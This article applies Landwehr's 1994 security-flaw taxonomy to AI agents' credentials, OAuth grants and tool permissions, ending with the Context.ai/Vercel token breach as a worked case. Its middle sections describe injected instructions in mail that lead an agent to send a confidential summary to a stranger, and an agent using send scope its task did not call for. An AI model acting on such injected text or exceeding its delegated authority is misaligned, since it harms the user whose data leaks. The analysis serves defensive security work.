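# Classifying attacks on AI agents' credentials and delegated permissions with Landwehr's taxonomy of security flaws

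## How AI agents hold and use authority that belongs to others

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as programs that search a mailbox, query a database or make a payment. Most of the authority for those actions belongs to someone else. For example, an agent might access an employee's mailbox and her employer's database with credentials (data that proves identity or authority to a service) that she or her employer supplied. Anyone who wants to misuse the mailbox therefore has a reason to attack the agent.

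A security flaw is a condition in a system that lets someone violate the system's security requirements. In 1994, Carl Landwehr and three colleagues classified 50 such flaws by how each had entered the system, when it had entered, and which component it was in. An analyst can classify a flaw in an AI agent the same way, but must first work out which program held which credential and who decided to use it.

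### The parties to one task

Suppose the employee, who is the user, asks her assistant to summarise this morning's mail and file a ticket for anything that is broken. Her request goes to a language model, which can only take in text and produce text. The *agent runtime*, an ordinary program that runs around the model, holds the agent's credentials and executes the actions the model requests. The runtime reaches the outside world through *tool servers*, programs that offer tools to agents. Here, one handles mail and another handles tickets. These servers connect to the mail provider and the ticket system, which are the services that store the data.

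To search the mailbox, the model writes the name of a tool and some arguments. The runtime reads that output, makes the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model therefore needs no credential of its own, and in a careful design it never receives one.

In a conventional web application, a known user asks for an operation and the server checks whether that user may have it. An AI agent adds more parties to this transaction. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and point out that the actor choosing the action, the user who wanted the task done, the runtime with the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. To keep these roles separate, they propose the rule that "the model proposes" an action and the surrounding system must still decide whether to allow it.

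Many runtimes talk to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. One count, which Surapani and colleagues cite, found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between that month and February 2026. A tool server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The term for these tools in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is "model-controlled": the model can find and invoke them on its own reading of the conversation. The list can change over time, so the tools on offer today may not be the ones the user saw when she set the assistant up. (MCP documents split the runtime in two. In the message sequence of Model Context Protocol (2026), a "host" starts each action and a "client" sends it to the server. Both belong to the agent runtime.)

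### Keys, tokens and grants

The simplest credential in the example is the API key for tickets. An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account holder, and any program that includes it in a request gets the access attached to it. The ticket tool server runs on the employee's laptop and reads the key from its environment, the settings that the operating system gives a program at start-up. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends this method for local servers. The official tool servers of Grafana, GitHub and Stripe all took a fixed key or token in their configuration, as the blogger peteski22 (2025) shows in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*.

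Surapani and colleagues observe that when an agent authenticates with a fixed key, the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a runtime that an attacker has taken over. If several agents share the key, the service cannot distinguish between them either. Sharing seems to be common, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running their agents on shared keys.

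Mail works differently, because the mailbox is personal and the employee should not have to hand over her password. Before OAuth, the standard that now governs this kind of access, people did hand over their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused: the application had to store the password, it got far more access than it needed, and the user could shut out one application only by changing the password for all of them. OAuth instead gives the application its own credential. In Hardt's example, a woman lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without telling it her password.

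Four roles take part. The *user* (in the standard, the "resource owner") can grant access to the data. The *client application* wants the access; this is the printing service, or the agent. The *resource server* holds the data. The *authorization server* checks who the user is, asks for her approval and issues tokens. In the usual sequence:

1. The client application sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with a statement of the access it wants.
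2. The user logs in there and approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the authorization server sends the client application a short-lived code. (Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.)
4. The client application exchanges the code for an *access token*.
5. It presents the access token to the resource server, which validates it and returns the data.

Hardt's text uses "authorization grant" for the item that the client application exchanges at step 4. In the wider sense, an *OAuth grant* is the user's recorded consent for an application to act on her account within a stated scope. The authorization grant is based on this consent, which outlasts it. The *scope* is the set of operations that the grant or token permits. In practice it is a list of short strings that the authorization server defines, such as `mail.read mail.send`, and the server may grant a narrower scope than the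 application requested.

Access tokens usually expire. To avoid sending the user back to the login page each time, the authorization server can also issue a *refresh token*, which the client application exchanges for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. The application never sends the refresh token to the resource server. Some agents don't act for a user, such as one that tidies a company's own database overnight. For these, Hardt's standard lets the application authenticate as itself and get a token in its own name.

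Most of these tokens are *bearer tokens*, credentials that work for whoever holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion standard on bearer tokens, does not require the holder to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so a copied token works as well as the original. It also defines error codes that a resource server uses to refuse a request. One means that the token is expired, revoked or malformed, and another means that the token is good but its scope is too narrow. The standard has no error code for a request that is valid and within scope but is not what the user wanted.

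### From the request to the ticket

Assume that the employee connected her mailbox last month and approved the consent screens. The task then runs as follows.

| Step | Credential in use, and its holder | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The user types her request | Her login to the assistant; she holds it | The user sets the goal |
| The runtime sends her text and the tool list to the model | An API key, if another company hosts the model; the runtime holds it | The model picks a tool and fills in its arguments |
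| The runtime receives the model's request to search the mail | None | The runtime applies its tool permissions and may ask the user |
| The runtime calls the mail tool server | An access token for that tool server; the runtime holds it | The tool server checks the token |
| The mail tool server calls the mail service | A different access token; the tool server holds it | The mail service checks the token |
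| The messages return to the model as text | None | The model writes the summary and asks for a ticket |
| The runtime calls the ticket tool server on the laptop | Usually none | The runtime applies its tool permissions again |
| The ticket tool server calls the ticket service | An API key; the ticket tool server holds it | The ticket service checks the key |

The OAuth roles occur twice in the mail half of this task. Towards the runtime, the mail tool server is a resource server. Towards the mail service it is a client application with a token of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to take a shortcut and forward the token that it received from the runtime. It must also refuse any token that an authorization server issued for some other recipient. (All this applies to tool servers that use MCP's authorization rules. Those rules are optional.)

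An agent's scopes can grow as it works. If the runtime's token is too narrow for a call, the tool server should reply with the scopes the call requires, and under the Model Context Protocol the runtime should then request a new token covering its earlier scopes plus the new ones. This prevents one approval from cancelling another, but a series of individually sensible approvals can leave an agent with a token for reading, sending and deleting when its current task needs only reading.

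*Tool permissions* are separate rules that set which tools an agent may call and with what approval. For example, an agent may be allowed to search mail freely, required to ask before sending it, and forbidden to delete it. The runtime enforces tool permissions, whereas the tool server and the service enforce scope, so a tool permission may block sending even when the token allows it. Someone who copies the token out of the runtime and uses it from another machine bypasses the tool permission.

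Runtimes usually implement "ask first" as an approval prompt, which shows the user a pending call and waits for a yes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the runtime show the arguments before sending them, but it leaves the design of the interaction to whoever builds the runtime. The user can learn almost nothing from "Send e-mail?", but adding the address and the text gives her something to judge, at least until she has seen so many prompts that she stops reading them. A runtime that uses a tool's self-description to decide when to ask is relying on text written by the tool server. MCP requires runtimes to distrust such descriptions unless they come from a trusted server.

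### Valid requests that nobody asked for

People often confuse authentication, authorization, and delegation. *Authentication* establishes who or what is making a request. *Authorization* determines whether the rules allow that request. *Delegation* passes authority from one party to another so that the second can act for the first.

Suppose the employee once asked her assistant to answer meeting invitations and gave it permission to send mail as well as read it. Today she asks only for a summary and a ticket. The agent finds a contractor's name in a thread about a broken printer and mails the contractor the whole summary, including confidential items. Authentication succeeds because the token is genuine and unexpired, and the mail service authorizes the call because the token's scope includes sending, even though the employee did not delegate sending any mail today.

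The service checks whether a request falls within the token's scope, not whether the user's task calls for it. Whenever the scope permits operations that the task does not call for, the agent can make requests that pass every check even though nobody asked for them.

It is hard to make *S* equal to *T* because *T* exists only as an English sentence. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the task, the permitted recipient or the limits on content. They would like to see an "authorization envelope", a machine-checkable statement of the operations, objects, recipients and time window that belong to one task. A user who types "summarise and send the report" has not written one, so the model infers the steps and may infer them wrongly even when there is no attacker.

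Longer delegation chains widen the gap. An agent may hand part of the work to a sub-agent, which calls a tool server, which calls a service. Each hop should narrow the authority it passes on, since a sub-agent that only summarises doesn't need permission to send. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single hop of delegation well but lacks a way to chain several. The service at the end of the chain may receive a credential that identifies some runtime but can't be traced to the employee or her request.

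### Injected instructions and the confused deputy

An agent can go wrong by itself, but someone else can also cause it to. An *injected instruction* is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent acts on it as a command. The runtime gives the model the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the mailbox as text, and the model has to infer from context which parts are instructions to follow. A stranger can add text to the mailbox by sending a message. Surapani and colleagues therefore describe the inbox as both something the agent needs authority to read and a source of hostile instructions. Web pages, shared documents, tickets and the agent's own stored memory can also carry such instructions.

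An agent can't simply ignore every request it finds in a message, because its task may be to act on them. If a colleague writes "the printer on the third floor is dead, please get someone to look at it", the employee wants the agent to open a ticket. An attack may be worded similarly, but it requests an action outside what the user delegated.

The pattern is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) was in a directory named SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name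 of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but other files in SYSX were sensitive too. He argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers the *capability*, a single item that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so a user who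 has no right to the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses authority received from one party on an object named by another, without checking that the authority and the object belong together. *Designation* is the naming of the object, recipient or request on which authority is used. At Tymshare, the staff supplied the authority and the user supplied the designation.

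An agent that follows an injected instruction fits the definition well. It uses the authority of the employee's token to send the summary to an address from a stranger's message. Hardy's compiler asked for a file name and received one, whereas the agent may take from the message both the address and the idea of sending anything at all. This difference is part of what makes such cases hard to classify.

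Tool servers can be deputies too. Under the 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool server that must remember something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send with later calls. MCP advises that, on servers that authenticate their callers, such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. A server that skips this check repeats Tymshare's mistake. MCP's documents mostly use "confused deputy" for a narrower case, described in its *Security Best Practices*, in which a tool server connects many client applications to an outside service under one fixed identity, and so lets one application benefit from the consent that a user gave for another.

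### What an attacker can aim at

In the employee's assistant an attacker has three targets: the stored credential, the grant, and the permission to call a tool.

Credentials are stored in the runtime's token store, the mail tool server's cache and logs, and the ticket tool server's environment, which is probably more places than the user suspects. Anyone who copies a credential can use it without the agent. Requests made with a stolen token "appear legitimate to resource servers", according to the Model Context Protocol. Approval prompts do not stop these requests, because they bypass the runtime that shows the prompts.

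In an attack on the grant, the attacker gets a consent recorded that should not exist, either for an application the attacker controls or for a wider scope than the user understood. The authorization server then issues genuine tokens, without the attacker touching any stored credentials. Deleting one of those tokens achieves little if the consent remains in place and a refresh token can be used to obtain another.

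An attacker who exploits an agent's permission to call a tool does not need to hold a credential. The agent makes the call with its usual token and from its usual machine, because something in the model's input led it to produce the call. The mail service's log may look entirely normal, and the evidence, if anyone kept it, is in the runtime's record of the model's input and the tool calls it produced. An attack on one target can also expose another. For example, an agent with permission to read files may open a file containing the ticket system's API key and send its contents to the attacker, who then has a stored credential and can use it without the agent.

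## Landwehr's 1994 scheme and its 50 cases

Landwehr, Bull and colleagues wrote *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (1994) to show where effort against security flaws should go. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should reduce them. If saboteurs plant most of the serious ones, an organisation may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers, carry out penetration testing, and buy virus detection. Choosing between these strategies requires data on how flaws arise, but the published reports were scattered and often lacked detail.

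Landwehr and three colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory gathered their 50 flaws from that literature. They call their three axes *genesis* (how a flaw entered the system), *time of introduction* and *location*. Each flaw has one main class on every axis, so the counts on each axis add up to 50.

A system's security requirements determine what counts as a flaw, so an analyst has to know them before looking for flaws. Letting users install their own programs is a flaw on an air traffic control system, but banning it on a home computer would be absurd. The home computers of the 1980s were harder to judge because most had no explicit security policy and did not even identify the person at the keyboard. Landwehr and colleagues decided that these machines had an implicit policy that software an owner buys should not delete all her files. Eight of the 50 cases depend on that decision.

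### What the scheme took from the 1970s

Two American projects had already sorted flaws in operating systems, the programs that share out a computer's memory, files and devices among its users.

The first, RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems), ran at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. Its final report, *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976), covers three systems and sorts flaws into seven categories. Two concern parameters, the values one program passes to another. A program may check them incompletely, or two programs may check them by different rules. In the other five, the system leaves confidential data where another user can read it, lets a value change between check and use, identifies or authorizes users inadequately, fails to enforce a limit stated in its documentation, or contains another logic error that a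 user can exploit. Abbott and colleagues concluded that at most about 15 basic flaws kept recurring because the machines and their operating systems had similar designs.

Landwehr and his coauthors give the example of a "confused-deputy" routine, which checks a user's parameters properly when the user calls it directly, but not when the same parameters arrive through a second routine. They classified the flaw as incomplete checking.

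The second project, Protection Analysis, ran at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. It aimed to make finding flaws depend less on the searcher's skill, according to the abstract of its 1978 final report in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*. The researchers described known errors as general patterns and then looked for them in other software. Using one of these patterns, they found previously unknown vulnerabilities in Multics, an early time-sharing system.

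The project recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems and reduced its original ten categories to four: domain, validation, naming and serialization errors. But the method proved hard to automate. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later taxonomy, attributes this to an incomplete procedure for turning defects into patterns. The project never published its database, which no longer existed by 1990. Landwehr and colleagues therefore made a readable public record one of their main goals.

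They took most of their classes for accidental flaws from these two projects, and added classes for deliberate flaws and the axes for time and location. RISOS described an incident with a template sentence with slots for the kind of user, the flaw, the resource reached, the method and the resulting loss. Of these, the 1994 scheme classifies only the flaw.

### Genesis

Genesis depends on the intention of whoever introduced the flaw, whatever a later attacker intends. A programmer's honest mistake is still an inadvertent flaw even if an intruder uses it to wreck a system.

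Ten of the 50 cases are *malicious* flaws. A *Trojan horse* is a program that appears to provide a useful service but exploits its user's rights in a way the user does not intend. A Trojan horse that copies itself into other programs is a *virus*. A *trapdoor* is hidden code that lets someone past the normal security checks in response to a special input, such as a PIN that a cash machine accepts for every card. A *time bomb* or *logic bomb* lies dormant until a certain date or event. Seven of the ten cases are viruses, two are Trojan horses that don't replicate, and one is a time bomb that an employee set off after losing his job. No case is classified mainly as a trapdoor.

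Another 8 flaws are *intentional but non-malicious*, meaning that a feature someone built deliberately turned out to breach security. In Version 6 of Unix, for instance, the command for switching to another user's account gave the caller full control of the system if it could not open the password file. The designers may have thought that someone would need that control to repair the system. But a user could cause the failure by opening as many files as the system allowed and then running the command.

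Three of these eight are *covert channels*, paths that carry information in a way the designers did not intend. Two are timing channels. In a timing channel, one program might signal to another by varying how heavily it uses the processor, while the other measures how long its own work takes. The third is a storage channel, in which one program sets a stored value and another reads it. Covert channels fit poorly in this class because, by definition, nobody put them there on purpose. Landwehr and colleagues justify the choice on the grounds that the channels often arise from resource sharing that the designers did intend, but elsewhere in the same paper describe a covert channel as something that probably entered inadvertently.

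The remaining 32 flaws are *inadvertent*, and fall into six classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | An example from the collection | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | A program fails to check that its input matches its assumptions | A Unix service accepted a line of text too long for the space set aside for it | 10 |
| Domain | The boundary between two protected areas leaks | A system call refused an unauthorized request but left the authorization file open | 7 |
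| Identification and authentication | A program performs a protected operation without sufficiently checking who asked and with what right | A Unix print command would delete any file, even the password file | 5 |
| Boundary condition | A program doesn't enforce a limit on size or resources | One Multics user could log in repeatedly until nobody else could | 4 |
| Serialization and aliasing | A value changes after the check and before its use, or one object has two names | An IBM system checked the password for one file and opened another, because the user had swapped the names | 2 |
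| Other logic error | Any other mistake that a user can exploit | Unix mail could show the wrong sender | 4 |

Landwehr and colleagues compare a secure system to a set of fences between pieces of software, with a keeper at each gate. In a validation error, a lazy gatekeeper doesn't check all of a traveller's credentials. A domain error is a hole in the fence. In a serialization error, the gatekeeper checks everything but gets distracted and forgets the result. In a boundary error, he sees that his queue is full, locks the gate and goes home. They offer no comparison for identification and authentication errors, and concede that these could count as validation errors. They kept a separate class because so many programs had failed to check the user's identity and authority.

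Hardy's confused deputy has no class of its own in this scheme, though several of the 50 flaws fit the definition. The Unix print command ran with the highest privileges on the system and used them to delete whichever file the user named. The mail program sendmail used the same privileges to display a file the user named, even if the user had no right to read it. Both flaws are under identification and authentication. A third Unix program, which sent messages to everyone logged in to a remote machine, took its list of destinations from a file that any user could edit. If someone added the password file to that list, the program would overwrite it. This flaw is under validation, as is the RISOS example. The classes don't separate confused deputies from other flaws, so a reader has to identify them from the descriptions.

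### Time of introduction

*Development* covers everything up to the first operational release, and 38 of the flaws date from it. Landwehr and colleagues divide this phase by the form the program had reached. Requirements, specification and design account for 22 flaws. *Source code*, which programmers write, accounts for 15. *Object code*, the machine-readable form a compiler produces from it, accounts for one. They wanted to separate flawed requirements from flawed specifications, but many of the records lacked the information to do so.

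*Maintenance* covers flaws introduced by controlled changes after the first release. It has 3 cases, all side effects of well-meant changes. For example, a hardware vendor modified the computers that ran Multics to fix one problem, but the modification let an instruction run with the protection checks switched off. The vendor had installed the modification on every machine of that type.

*Operation* covers patches to software while it is in use, including unauthorized ones such as those made by a virus. It has 9 flaws, all malicious. (The tenth malicious flaw, Thompson's compiler, was introduced during development.) The collection therefore contains no honest mistake that someone made while running a system. The closest is a Unix case where many sites had set up the mail directory so that any user could write to it, which let a user replace another person's mail file and eventually take over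 the machine. Landwehr and colleagues mainly blamed the mail program, which failed to check permissions, and assigned the flaw to source code.

### Location

The third axis records the component where the flaw is introduced or discovered. Landwehr and colleagues chose its classes to help analysts decide where to look first.

| Location | What belongs there | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system: initialization | Start-up code and the initial configuration | 8 |
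| Operating system: memory management | Allocation of storage space | 2 |
| Operating system: process management | Allocation of processor time to running programs | 10 |
| Operating system: device management | Input, output and networking | 3 |
| Operating system: file management | Long-term storage and access to files | 6 |
| Operating system: identification and authentication | User names, passwords and the routines that check them | 5 |
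| Operating system: other or unknown | Flaws that fit none of the classes above | 1 |
| Support software: privileged utilities | Shared programs with special rights, such as a mail service | 10 |
| Support software: unprivileged utilities | Shared programs without special rights, such as a compiler | 1 |
| Application | Programs without special rights that few people share | 1 |
| Hardware | Flaws that did not begin as errors in a program | 3 |

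Of the 50 flaws, 35 are in operating systems, 11 are in support software, and 4 are elsewhere. A program that a manufacturer has built into a chip still counts as software.

Landwehr and his coauthors considered dividing the operating system by security function instead, with classes such as access checking, but decided against it because the code for one security function often lies in several parts of a system. A reviewer can more easily identify all the code for process management than all the code for access control. Dividing by security function would also have repeated part of the genesis axis, which is why "identification and authentication" appears on both the genesis and location axes. As a genesis class, it means an inadequate check in any program, while as a location it means the part of the operating system that handles logins and passwords. Of the five flaws in that location,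 only one is also in the genesis class of the same name.

### Rules for doubtful cases

Analysts who apply the scheme soon have to decide whether a flaw arose in design or in coding. If the code clearly does what the specification called for, Landwehr and colleagues attribute the flaw to the specification. In the Multics login flaw, for example, the system limited total logins but not logins per user, and the programmers had built what the designers specified.

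Under the rule, a flaw counts as a source code flaw if it shows in the code and nobody can confirm that the flawed code matches the specification. Early Multics let anyone place a file in any user's directory by submitting a deck of punched cards. One of the designers recalled that the file was supposed to go into a protected directory, from which the recipient would copy it. Landwehr and his co-authors suppose that the programmer found this too complicated and left it out, so the flaw is classified under source code.

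Landwehr and colleagues did not always follow the second rule. One Unix program ran commands for users on other machines after checking that each command was on a permitted list. It missed some of the characters that separate one command from the next, so a command after a missed separator was not checked. They write that this seems to be an error in the implementation, though they had not seen the specification and weren't sure one had ever existed. Under their rule the flaw belongs to source code, but they assigned it to design, with a question mark.

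The question mark means that the authors chose the most probable class on thin evidence. Fourteen of the 50 cases carry at least one. There are eight on time, seven on genesis and only three on location. It is usually easier to find the faulty component than to learn, years later, what its makers were thinking or at which stage they went wrong. (These marks record only the authors' own doubts. Whether other analysts would choose the same classes takes a separate test.)

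A case can also have a secondary class, shown in parentheses. For example, many Unix distributions included a version of sendmail with its debugging option switched on, and the option let a stranger run commands on the machine. The main class is intentional but non-malicious, since a developer presumably added the option to help find errors. The secondary class is trapdoor, because somebody may have left the option there on purpose, and there is some evidence that it came back at least once after someone had noticed and removed it.

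One incident may involve several flaws. If a Trojan horse leaks secrets through a covert channel, the Trojan horse and the channel are separate flaws, and each gets its own set of classes.

### Thompson's compiler on all three axes

Landwehr and colleagues' case U1 comes from Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson described a C compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a trapdoor to the object code, so that a password known to the attacker opens a particular account. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both hidden functions to that version, so upgrading to that version doesn't remove them.

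An analyst must first decide which of two flaws to classify, the virus in the compiler or the trapdoor in the login program. Landwehr and colleagues chose the virus, and noted that one could count the trapdoor separately.

The genesis is malicious, since nobody writes such code by accident. The code is a Trojan horse because the programmer who runs the compiler wants a translation and unknowingly gets extra code with it. It is also a virus because it copies itself into the next compiler. The secondary class is trapdoor.

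The time of introduction is development, at the object-code stage. The compiler adds the harmful code while translating the source, so a reviewer could read all the source code of the login program without finding the trapdoor. Object code hides it well because people can hardly read object code. Landwehr and colleagues don't discuss how the first infected compiler came about, and that event might need a different class.

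The flaw's location is support software, in the subcategory of unprivileged utilities. A compiler needs no special rights, and a flaw in such a program normally harms only the person who runs it. This flaw can affect the whole system because people use the compiler to build the system's next release. If the trapdoor were a separate case, its location would presumably be the operating system's identification and authentication functions, which the login program performs.

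None of these three assignments has a question mark, although as of 1994 nobody had revealed whether anyone had ever installed such a compiler. The paper describes all the cases, "except possibly one", as actual flaws in released products, and this case is presumably the exception.

### What the counts can support

Nearly half of the inadvertent flaws are validation errors in design, validation errors in source code, or domain errors in design, with five of each. If the collection were representative, this would be a reason to take more care over input checks and protection boundaries early in development. Landwehr and colleagues draw this inference only to show how someone with better data could use the scheme. They make no claim about how common each kind of flaw is.

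Landwehr and his co-authors picked the cases by hand. Each case needed a description clear enough for someone classifying it to understand the threat, and the potential damage had to be more than superficial. Partly to avoid helping attackers, they used only flaws that were already public and relatively old. Their choices affected the counts. Eight of the ten cases in the malicious class are viruses and Trojan horses on personal computers, included as "a few examples" of a known problem. Including four or twelve instead would have changed the malicious share considerably.

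Small differences in the counts mean even less, because a security failure often has several causes and the choice of class can depend on a fine distinction. One Unix flaw, for example, could plausibly be placed in at least three locations. A program failed to check the length of a user's new name, which could leave a blank line in the password file. A second routine then turned the blank line into a valid account with full privileges and no password. No specification prohibited such accounts. Landwehr and his coauthors placed the flaw in the operating system's identification and authentication functions and listed the alternatives.

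The scheme also covers only individual flaws in systems as their makers built them. It has no category for general properties such as the amount of software a system must trust, even though a system that must trust a lot of code is more likely to contain flaws.

The focus on operating systems matters most when applying the scheme to AI agents, because agent runtimes are mostly applications. Landwehr and colleagues did not try to sort the flaws of database, word-processing or e-mail programs, and encouraged others to do so. They knew that applications often enforce their own detailed access rules, which an attacker can defeat while the operating system's rules hold. The only application case in the 1994 collection is the dismissed employee's time bomb. Landwehr and colleagues put a question mark on its location and could not tell what technical flaw, if any, had made it possible. *A Software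 Flaw Taxonomy* later called the existing schemes "sadly out-of-date" for modern software, though MITRE lists the 1994 paper among the sources of its Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

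## Preparing a case: separating attack, flaw and harm

Landwehr's three questions apply to flaws, but an analyst usually starts from an incident report, which describes an attack. One paragraph of the report may mention a downloaded game cheat, a stolen token and a leaked database password without identifying which of them is a flaw. The analyst has to separate the attack, the flaw and the harm before assigning any class.

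Weber, Karger and Paradkar distinguish flaws from vulnerabilities and attacks in *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*. A *vulnerability* is a means by which a hostile party can successfully violate a system's security, and an *attack* is the tool or technique that party uses to find and exploit one. Every vulnerability comes from at least one flaw, but different flaws can cause the same vulnerability, and a flaw causes none while another part of the system masks it. An analyst who opens one case per incident will therefore lose flaws that happened to occur together. (Masked flaws don't show up in incident reports at all, so any collection built from incidents will miss them.)

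*Harm* is the loss that follows from the attack. An analyst of agent incidents should record it separately from the flaw, as RISOS did.

### From an incident report to case records

The following procedure, including its case record, is a proposal made here and not part of the 1994 scheme.

1. Write the chain of events. Each link says who did what, to which system and with which credential. Include what innocent people did, such as approving a consent screen. Leave out the attacker's name, skill and motives.
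2. State the security requirement that each link broke. Companies seldom publish their requirements, so the analyst often has to write down the one that the system's owner must have relied on, and mark it as assumed.
3. Open one case record for each flaw. A flaw is a condition that an inspector could have found the day before the attack. Two conditions get two records if repairing one would leave the other in place.
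4. Note the evidence and the unknowns. For each statement, record who first made it, on what date and how firmly.

When a link in the chain clearly broke a requirement but nobody has explained how, the analyst should leave it as a gap instead of inventing a flaw to fill it.

### The breach at Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. Context.ai makes AI agents. In June 2025 it released an office suite whose agents built documents and presentations and could also act in a user's other applications, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

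In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, the servers and storage it rented from Amazon. It stopped the access, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, told one affected customer, and closed the environment and the consumer product. On 19 April, after hearing from Vercel, it said the intruder had "likely" taken OAuth tokens belonging to some users. The intruder also appeared to have used one of them to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, which Vercel's staff use for mail and files. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the consumer product with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai said Vercel's own settings appeared to have permitted this.

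Vercel (2026) describes how the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, moved from there into an internal Vercel environment, and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and developers often keep API keys and database passwords in them. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value back. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any variables marked this way.

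Vercel revised this description as it investigated. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) goes straight from the Google account to "some Vercel environments". The employee's Vercel account appears only in the later version, so an analyst working from the first would miss that step. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

How the intruder first got into Context.ai is less certain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that Lumma, a malicious program that copies saved passwords and keys, infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. The browser history included searches for cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace and for three services that developers use. Hudson Rock, which collects data stolen by such programs, calls a connection between the infection and the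 intrusion "highly probable" because the infection came a month earlier and was the only one it had on record at Context.ai.

That is circumstantial evidence. Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention malware, and Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) says the connection "remains unconfirmed". But the timeline in Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks the infection as confirmed, citing Hudson Rock, Context.ai's bulletin and CyberScoop. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* relies on Hudson Rock for the infection, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Trend Micro also corrected the first version of its report, which had dated the original compromise to June 2024 and said the attacker had access for 22 months instead of about two. Because reports can change in this way, each statement in a record needs a date.

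Neither company suggests that anyone tricked an agent or that a model selected a harmful action. The agent product mattered because it held tokens for many people's accounts. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted in The Hacker News, says agent platforms make this kind of theft worse because they collect grants with wide scopes, usually at young companies without mature security programs.

### Links, requirements and gaps

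The table covers the first two steps of the procedure and notes the evidence for each link. All the requirements are assumed because neither company published its own.

| What happened | Requirement broken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A Vercel employee gives Context.ai's application "Allow All" permissions on a company account | Outside applications get only the access to company accounts that Vercel has accepted | *Security Update*; exact scopes unknown |
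| Malware copies credentials from a Context.ai employee's computer | Only trusted programs run on computers that hold company credentials | Hudson Rock; connection to the later links unconfirmed |
| An intruder enters Context.ai's AWS environment | Only Context.ai's staff and programs may enter | *Security Update*; firm |
| The intruder copies users' OAuth tokens | Only Context.ai's application may use those tokens | *Security Update*; "likely" |
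| The intruder uses a token and takes over the employee's Google account | Nobody but the employee controls the account | Both companies; method unpublished |
| The intruder enters the employee's Vercel account, then an internal environment | Only authorized staff may enter | Vercel; method unpublished |
| The intruder reads customers' variables | Only the customer and its programs can read its keys | Vercel; firm |

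The two rows with unpublished methods leave gaps in the case. An OAuth token lets an application read mail or files within its scope, but it doesn't normally give control of the whole account, so something else probably happened between the use of the token and the takeover. Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have reached Vercel's internal systems through single sign-on (one login that opens several systems), passwords found in mail or files, or another connected tool. Any of these could involve a further flaw. CyberScoop reports that Vercel declined to answer its questions.

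Hudson Rock hints at a different route into Vercel. The infected employee belonged to Context.ai's own team on Vercel's hosting platform and had opened that team's page of environment variables. Hudson Rock thinks the stolen logins helped the attacker move into Vercel. The companies say instead that the attacker went through the Vercel employee's Google account. An analyst should follow the companies' version, because they had access to the systems involved, and record Hudson Rock's route as an unknown.

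Trend Micro also classifies the incident with ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, using labels such as "Trusted Relationship" and "Valid Accounts". These labels describe what the attacker did, and "Valid Accounts" would apply whatever flaw had given the attacker the account. An analyst can therefore include them in the description of the attack but not in the field for the flaw. The same applies to Vercel chief executive Guillermo Rauch's suspicion that AI had greatly sped up the attackers.

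The case record has a separate field for harm. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of customers with exposed variables and later a small number of additional accounts. It also found compromised accounts that it judged unrelated to the breach, which should stay out of the record. One customer said that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, about a leaked key that had existed only at Vercel. Trend Micro rightly treats this as a single report. A seller using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters asked $2 million for data supposedly taken from Vercel, but an analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an imposter.

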